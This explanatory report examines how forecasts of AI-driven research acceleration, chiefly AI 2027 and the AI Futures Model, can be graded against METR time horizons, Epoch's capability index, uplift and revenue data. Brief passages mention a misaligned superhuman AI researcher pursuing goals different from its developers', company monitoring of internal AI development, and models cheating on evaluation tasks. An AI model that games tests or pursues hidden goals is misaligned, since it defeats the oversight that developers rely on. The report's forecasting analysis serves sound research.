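# Checking forecasts of AI-driven research acceleration against capability and revenue data

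## What acceleration forecasts predict and why they are checked early

Forecasts of AI-driven research acceleration predict that AI systems will do a growing share of AI research and that this will speed up AI progress. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make a new model by writing software, running experiments on large numbers of computer chips, and training the model with the methods that worked. AI models already write some of that software. If a better model can do more of the work, the next model arrives sooner and does even more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as AI speeding up the development of later AI systems.

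The best-known forecast of AI-driven research acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, with dates and numbers attached to each step. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, summarized the plot on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Through 2025 and 2026, AI systems mostly get better at coding and begin to speed up research. Early in 2027 they come close to fully automating coding, and about a year later they reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Everything after 2026 in the story depends on the claim, stated in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that coding agents become good enough to give AI research a substantial boost.

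The authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

### From automated coding to automated research

The AI Futures Project's simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), divides AI progress into milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the simulation, an AC is defined more exactly as an AI that, with 5% of a present-day AI company's computing power and no human programmers, could do the company's coding as fast as its human programmers would without AI. This is a weaker requirement than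 the headline milestone in the original 2025 forecasts, the "superhuman coder". That was an AI as productive as a company would be if every programmer matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and existed in 30 copies. Dates for the two milestones are therefore not directly comparable.

An automated coder (AC) speeds up programming, but somebody still has to decide what to try. Experiments need chips, and the company has a limited number of them, so past a certain point faster programming only means more experiments waiting to run. Progress then depends on how much the company learns from each experiment. The forecasters call this skill research taste, which covers setting directions, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

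A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that can do all the coding and whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company with a SAR would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder (AC), so it cannot arrive before an AC does. The gap between the two depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

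Both milestones concern only AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a broader milestone, defined as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the simulation, TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The authors admit that their conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough.

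In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi treats a quick step from a SAR to TED-AI as close to automatic, because a company that has a SAR can use it to build better AI. In the AI Futures Model, progress can also stall. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the gains from taste are large enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. That sum never exceeds two, so on paper capability becomes infinite within two years. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, growth slows, and further progress depends on getting more chips. The model's simulations include both takeoffs that last months and takeoffs that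 stall.

### Four kinds of indicator

Forecasters in this field rely on four indicators, quantities that are observable now and should change before the milestone arrives.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to successive models. The most important one here is the time horizon, which is how long a task, measured in skilled-human working time, a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, measures it on programming and research tasks. The time horizon matters for the AC because a model that can finish longer tasks needs a human less often, and at some length should not need one at all. Nobody knows what that length is. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would need to be a hundred years.

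Revenue is a cruder measure of capability than benchmark scores, but high scores alone cannot inflate it. Customers pay for AI that does useful work, so rising revenue is evidence of ability outside test conditions. It also pays for the chips used to train the next model. The simplest forecast extends the revenue trend until AI earns most of the world's income. The AI Futures Project gives this forecast some weight, but concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and that no particular level of revenue marks the arrival of an AC.

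Uplift is the factor by which AI help raises the output of human workers. Coding uplift covers only programming. It is closely connected to the AC, because each remaining engineer gets more done as AI takes over more of the coding. Kokotajlo thought coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than the time horizon if the data existed. With his settings, the simulation reaches a tenfold speedup in coding at about the time AI has the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company, so coding uplift is also loosely tied to the SAR. Uplift is hard to measure, however. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated speed uplift from "value" uplift, which counts what workers and their managers would find valuable. An engineer who uses AI to produce twenty extra charts a week is working much faster but may be adding very little value.

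The pace of progress is how fast models improve per year compared with earlier years. It is the measure closest to what the forecasts predict, which is faster progress. But progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips, hires more people or finds better data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore covers both the change in pace and the part of it due to AI, called the AI-attributable acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy combines the two in a threshold. The threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause of the difference.

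### Uplift is not acceleration

Uplift and acceleration can differ widely, but they are easy to confuse because both are stated as multipliers. A small example shows the difference.

If half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms, each contributes 0.5 to a total of 1 unit a year. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would raise the total to 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, making overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

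Now suppose that AI doubles the output of the researchers instead, and the stock of chips for experiments stays the same. Algorithmic progress does not double, because the researchers have twice as many ideas and no more room to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which

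$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

Doubling labor alone multiplies software progress by 2 to the power 0.55, or about 1.46. Put that into the sum above and the total is 0.5 + 0.73 = 1.23. So an uplift of 2x has become an acceleration of 1.23x. The same arithmetic for other values gives:

| Researchers' output | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
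|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.46x | 1.23x |
| 4x | 2.14x | 1.57x |
| 7.4x | 3x | 2x |

Coding uplift affects overall AI progress only through its effect on researchers' output. If a researcher spends half the week programming and AI makes that programming ten times faster, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so output rises by about 1.8x. Under the formula, that makes algorithmic progress 1.39x as fast and overall progress about 1.2x as fast. A company could therefore have 10x faster coding and only a 20% gain in the pace of AI progress at the same time. An overall acceleration of 1.5x would need researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive, which is why Lifland and colleagues treat a given multiplier on overall progress as much more significant than the same multiplier on employees' output.

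The even split and the exponents are assumptions, and people who study the question disagree about the exchange rate between uplift and overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through this channel would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took that to mean about 40x and thought it far too high. He guessed around 5x, applied to how fast the researchers work. Making researchers faster helps more than increasing their number by the same factor. In the AI Futures Model, 25 times as many programmers help about as much as programmers who work five times as fast. The same uplift survey could support either alarm or calm, depending on which estimate is used.

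The exchange rate between researcher productivity and software progress also changes. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more chips, and if labor and research compute both double, software progress doubles under the formula. Tadepalli argues that AI should not get all the credit in that case. Over longer periods, diminishing returns reduce the effect of a productivity gain. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* contained an implicit assumption that a permanent 2x uplift in software research would make software efficiency grow twice as fast forever. Its authors had not noticed this, and they corrected it in the December 2025 model.

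### Why nobody waits for the milestone

Forecasts of AI-driven research acceleration need to be checked before their dates arrive, because the decisions that depend on them must be made earlier. Anthropic, for example, plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, by the time AI doubles its pace of progress. It has to start that work before the doubling happens. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that each new model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to check that it is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. For Lifland and colleagues, the decision is whether to slow or pause frontier development. Doing so is of little use once a misaligned SAR, one whose goals differ from its developers', is already doing the research.

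The milestone may also be hard for outsiders to recognize, because an AC is defined by what a company would rather give up, and outsiders can't see that choice. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, which would at least let outsiders follow progress toward the milestone.

Some of the measurements will also become impractical. Longer tasks cost METR far more to build and to time with human workers. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up on measuring time horizons, leaving nobody able to tell steady exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth.

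Early checks also hold forecasters accountable. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that they made concrete predictions partly so that people could later evaluate who had been right. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect the milestones sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled.

These checks bear much more directly on when AI will automate coding than on what happens next. In the scenario's first two years, AI gets steadily better at coding, and a forecast can be right about that slower period but wrong about the explosion that follows. Kokotajlo expected 2026 to bring little evidence about how fast AI would improve after the AC, and thought that disputes over how to model that period mattered more than new data. As thezvi points out, small differences in acceleration also lead to large differences in dates.

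### The AI Futures Project's publications

The group has revised its forecasts in public several times:

- April 2025: the *AI 2027* scenario, with supplementary forecasts on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, security and AI goals.
- December 2025: the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that replaced the separate timelines and takeoff models of *AI 2027*.
- February 2026: a grading of the scenario's predictions against events.
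- April 2026: the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in which the AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates.
- August 2026: a further update, in which the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue to the time horizon as ways of estimating when the AC will arrive.
- November 2026: the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the group wrote in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, and which concentrates on the SAR instead of the AC.

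## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked

To check a forecast against data, people need to know the quantity it concerns, the source that will supply the figure, the starting value, the date, the probability, and the conditions under which the forecast applies. Forecasters often leave some of these out. Whoever grades the forecast then has to fill in the missing details, usually after seeing the result, so two fair-minded graders can reach opposite verdicts.

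### Turning two passages of *AI 2027* into claims

In a footnote to the mid-2025 chapter of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks. They compared this with 38% for OpenAI's Operator agent and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert. The footnote includes a quantity and a starting value, but no exact date, probability or rule about whose scores count.

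Within six months, readers were arguing about the gaps. By then the makers of OSWorld had replaced it with a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader compared the forecast with the 62% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on the new version in late September, and concluded that the forecast was a month early and three points too high. Another reader objected that these were different tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while Operator's score fell from 38% to 31%, so the starting value also depends on the version. The forecast implied a gain of 27 points over Operator. On the new version Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31 points higher than Operator, which exceeds the forecast gain even though its 62% falls short of the forecast score.

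They also disagreed about whether the deadline was the beginning or the end of August, which matters for a forecast made only four or five months ahead. Four days after Sonnet 4.5's result, a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% by making ten attempts and choosing the best, and the footnote leaves unclear whether that counts.

Narrative passages take more work to turn into checkable forecasts. In the March 2027 chapter, OpenBrain's new model is a superhuman coder, and the company runs enough copies to equal 50,000 of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster. The authors predict that OpenBrain's algorithms will then improve four times as fast as they would without AI. Checking that prediction is a better test than looking for layoffs, which the authors did not predict, since OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage the copies.

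Here is one way to complete both claims:

| | Computer-use score | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Best OSWorld score by a public agent, one attempt per task | Speed of algorithmic progress at the leading AI company, relative to no AI help |
| Source | The benchmark's makers | An outside assessor with access to the company |
| Starting value | 38% | The assessor's estimate for April 2025 |
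| Forecast | 65% | 4x |
| Date | August 31, 2025 | March 31, 2027 |
| Probability | Not given; 50% is the natural reading | Not given; probably below 50% |
| Conditions | None given | None given |

The second claim remains much harder to grade, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. Even the starting value is an estimate, and the scenario's authors have since lowered it.

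Forecasts in this field often omit probabilities. Anthropic predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's wording, such as "we expect", seems to imply a probability above 50%, while other statements are less clear. It also warns that public evidence could arrive late if companies don't release their most powerful models.

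### Mode, median and scenario date

The probability for the superhuman coder is probably below 50% because 2027 was the authors' most likely year and not the year by which they thought it more likely than not. The most likely year is the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The two differ when a distribution is skewed, and forecasts of AI milestones nearly always are, since a milestone can't arrive before today but could be decades away. Here is an invented example:

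| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 25% | 30% |
| 2028 | 18% | 48% |
| 2029 | 12% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but the median is early 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs gives a 70% chance that 2027 will end without the milestone, so they shouldn't be very surprised if it does. The median also moves later as time passes without the milestone. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, half of the remaining 70% falls before about the middle of 2030, so the median moves back by more than a year even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about AI.

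The date when something happens in a scenario need not be the mode or the median of the writers' forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when drafting of *AI 2027* began in early 2024, but 2028 by the time it was published. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that nearly everyone on the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it. At the launch, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that people treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about a one in five chance of things moving at least that fast.

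A scenario can also predict events too early if its writers choose the most likely duration for each step. Suppose a story has six steps, and each takes three months with 50% probability, six months with 30% and twelve months with 20%. Choosing the most likely duration for every step gives a total of 18 months, but the average total is about 34 months, and the chance that all six steps take three months is one in 64. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* raised this problem, and one of the scenario's authors replied that the team had not worked purely in this way and had also tried to make the whole trajectory plausible. He added that 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of the superhuman coder, so it was not a sum of likely steps. The objection therefore weakens the story's month-by-month dates more than it weakens the claim that 2027 was the most likely year.

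### The "delayed" prediction

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and that his timelines had been longer than 2027 when it was published and were now a bit longer still. That month, he and his colleagues added a note to the scenario's foreword explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were later. The AI Futures Model, published on December 31, gave new dates.

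News coverage in January 2026 presented the new dates as a retreat. The Guardian's story, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, described automated coding as likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027" and gave 2034 for superintelligence. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but it still compared the old guess with the new dates. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) retold the story under a headline about an expert who had changed his mind.

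The AI Futures Project responded on January 27 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that several articles had implied it was once confident about 2027. It also objected that articles had compared an old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. These are different statistics, and the second can also differ from the median of many simulations. Finally, it objected that several articles had attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo when it used Lifland's settings. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or new mode prominently, and it changed the default. It also emailed each publication, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

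The clarification lists both men's medians for AGI, which the group equates with TED-AI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the authors assume, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years after publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had slipped, but they overstated the slip by comparing the scenario's 2027 with the new 2034, which suggests about seven years.

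The critics in the coverage had other complaints. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction" and some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He was judging the original scenario, so the new dates don't affect his criticism. Someone who agrees with him about the ending can still grade the OSWorld forecast. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said that AI would need far more practical skills for such a scenario, and that real-world inertia would delay complete societal change. The point about inertia concerns a different quantity, since a company could automate its own coding long before society changed. Henry Papadatos, head of the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued that "AGI" means less now that AI systems are already quite general. That is a good reason to forecast something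 narrower, such as an Automated Coder (AC).

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. They thought this would be more informative than guessing how much slowing to expect. Their earlier supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them were assuming there would be none. The change makes older and newer dates harder to compare, because excluding slowdowns removes some of the later possible dates and so makes the median earlier, even if the forecaster's view of the technology is the same.

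On a strict reading, the condition failed almost at once. Two days after the update, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

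If a pause breaks the forecast's condition, the forecast is strictly void, but it makes more sense to allow for the length of the pause and grade what remains. Otherwise, a pause of a few weeks could excuse a miss of several years. If every company stopped for three months and then carried on from the same point, later milestones would arrive about three months late. The delay would usually be shorter than the pause, because some research continues and new chips keep arriving. Lasting limits on how companies use their own models are harder to allow for, since they slow the work without stopping it.

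In August, for example, Kokotajlo gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. If it arrived in February 2028 after three months of industry-wide pauses, subtracting the pauses would put its arrival almost exactly at his median. If it still hadn't arrived by April 2030, the forecast would look bad, because three months of pauses can't explain a delay of at least 29 months. Missing the November 2027 date alone would show little, even without pauses, because he gave a 50% chance that the AC wouldn't arrive by then.

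The condition makes the forecasts harder to refute only when the milestone is late. Slowdowns can't make an AC arrive sooner, so an arrival well before the forecast dates would count against the forecast whether or not companies had paused. The wide range of dates makes the forecasts much harder to refute than the condition does. In the same update, Halstead's 90% date for the AC was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070. Neither forecast could clearly fail through lateness in the next twenty years, so the earlier indicators are far more useful for testing them.

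By November, Lifland and colleagues had reworded the condition as "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is easier to apply, because every company spends some time on safety tests and so none moves quite as fast as it could. But a forecaster still needs to define "substantial", and could do so in advance, for example by counting only pauses of frontier training that last more than three months at the leading company.

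### When the milestone changes

Changing the milestone can also make a forecast's date appear to move when it hasn't, or hide a real change. The AI Futures Project has changed its headline milestone twice, from the superhuman coder to the weaker AC and then to the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one author said the project switched to the AC because it seemed a more appropriate milestone.

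Between April 2025 and August 2026, Lifland probably came to expect a superhuman coder later than he had before, even though his two forecasts gave similar dates. In April 2025 his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and in August 2026 his median for the AC was January 2030. The AC is easier to reach, and the second forecast also assumed that nobody would slow down. Both differences should have made the second date earlier.

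A shift in the other direction is easy to miss in Kokotajlo's dates. In August 2026 his median for the AC was November 2027, and in November 2026 he and his colleagues announced that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Someone who took both to mean "AI automates AI research in 2027" would see no change. But in August Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, so his median for that milestone had moved at least a year earlier in three months. Forecasters can prevent this confusion by publishing an updated date for the old milestone whenever they introduce a new one.

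## Checking against capability benchmarks

Forecasters' earliest checks on *AI 2027* used benchmarks, because each new model comes with new scores. Individual benchmarks can become too easy within a year or two, so forecasters rely mainly on two longer series: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number.

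### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to two working days or more. Each task is self-contained, comes with clear instructions, and has a result that a program can score.

METR then finds out how long the tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

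Next, METR gives the model tools for running commands and editing files, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

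where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. To get the 80% horizon, METR finds the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's time horizon on METR's original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a β of about 0.57. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

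A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and the model usually works several times faster.

METR's human times are probably longer than an expert who knew the project would need, because its testers start each task without that knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap at up to tenfold. If it were tenfold for every task, all the horizons would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would not change. A forecast that depends on reaching a particular horizon would then be about 13 months too early, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at four months each.

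### METR's results from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

METR's 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
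| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, an expanded set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon could therefore be as low as 4.3 hours.

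*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the series in November with new METR tasks, some much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

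Several other doubling times are in circulation. METR's January figures differ in the models they cover and in the tasks behind them:

| Doubling time | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (about 7 months) | 2019 onward | Original 170 |
| 165 days | 2023 onward | Original 170 |
| 131 days | 2023 onward | Enlarged set of 228 |
| 109 days | 2024 onward | Original 170 |
| 89 days | 2024 onward | Enlarged set of 228 |

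The enlarged set also gives 196 days for the whole period, but only because METR kept the old values for models from before 2023.

The commonly quoted four-month figure has more than one origin. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave it as a possible faster pace for 2024, alongside the seven-month trend since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. The main result of METR's original chart was seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the chart's result as four.

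Changing the tasks can alter the trend even when the models stay the same. The enlarged task set lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. These changes shortened the horizon's doubling time between the two models from 188 days to 148. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

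### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI solves a different problem, which is that models often take different tests. Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks by estimating a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time. It also uses a logistic curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

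Suppose model X scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. Models Y and Z each score 50%, but Y was tested only on the easy benchmark and Z only on the hard one. If *a* is 1 for both benchmarks, Y is 1.39 units below X and Z is 1.39 units above X. The formula puts Z 2.77 units ahead of Y, even though they share no benchmark. With dozens of benchmarks and many models, Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the scores.

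The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty leaves *C − D* and all the predicted scores unchanged. The size of a unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every *a* also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It found that the best models improved by about 0.6 raw units a year, or roughly 14 or 15 points on the published scale.

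GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130, because the ratio of two scores depends on where Epoch sets the zero. Comparing growth rates is safer. A rate of 15 points a year is nearly twice a rate of 8, and that ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit Epoch chooses. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even this comparison needs a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has one. The logistic formula is an assumption, and a different formula could stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

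Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, a 90% acceleration, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated in 2024, but by 40%. Both measures support the claim that progress sped up, but by different amounts, so forecasters who predict that AI progress will "double in speed" have to say which measure they mean.

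Estimates of the growth since 2024 are closer together. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Epoch's later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch associates the 2024 acceleration with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, so faster growth in the ECI isn't by itself evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

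Linear growth in the ECI is compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

### How the fitting window changes the verdict

The starting date of a trend can determine whether progress appears to be accelerating. Epoch scores o1-mini, from September 2024, at 136.6, o1, from December 2024, at 142.7, GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. The best score rose by 15.8 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

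The estimated acceleration depends on which model starts the earlier period. Measuring from o1 to GPT-5 gives 11.5 points a year, which implies that progress has since accelerated by more than a third. Starting three months earlier with o1-mini gives 14.8 points a year, and almost all of the acceleration disappears. Uncertainty in o1-mini's score has a similar effect, since Epoch's 90% interval of 133 to 138 would put the earlier rate anywhere between 13 and 19 points a year.

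Company figures need the same care. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The article compares this with Epoch's 14, but Epoch's figure starts in late 2024. The public scores have risen by 15.8 points a year since August 2025, so most of the gap comes from the start dates. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's internal index has accelerated much more, to 1.9 times its earlier rate.

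Whether a new time horizon is ahead of the trend also depends on the period used to fit the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. Starting from there, the trend would have reached about 14 hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra a little over nine months later if horizons doubled every 196 days, 24 hours if they doubled every 131 days, and 48 hours if they doubled every 89 days. If Astra's horizon of a working week means 40 hours, it was far above the trend since 2019 and slightly below the trend since 2024. This comparison is only approximate because METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

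Short windows respond faster to real changes but give more weight to each new model. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that METR's horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but that the horizon was well short of the eight hours some arguments for very fast progress had suggested by then. Less than four months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 reached double GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks.

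When checking a long-range forecast, it is best to choose the window before seeing the new result and to report at least one longer window as well. If the verdict depends on the window, the new result is not enough to judge the forecast.

### Comparing the series with *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* forecasts included a path for the 80% time horizon in which each doubling took less time than the last. A commenter on tdo's post read this path as reaching four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes that August, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the path.

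That verdict was premature, because Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the line. METR's new tasks may explain part of the recovery, since they raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% without any change in the model.

By November 2026, the gap was much larger. According to Naam, the scenario's path had reached tasks that take people months. His comparison of benchmark estimates with OpenAI's internal data implies that OpenAI's models had an 80% horizon of about nine hours. At one doubling every four months, going from nine hours to one working month would take about 17 more months. When a forecast path keeps steepening, a small delay can become a large one within a year, even if models keep improving at a steady exponential rate.

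METR also found that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. News accounts of the November report describe the exponential trend as continuing. This is evidence against growth having already become faster than exponential. It is weaker evidence against a later shift, because that might not come until AI does much more of the research.

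The benchmark forecasts for 2025 also overestimated progress on coding. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. A commenter on tdo's post put the best score at about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% after GPT-5. By these figures, models had made about half of the forecast gain.

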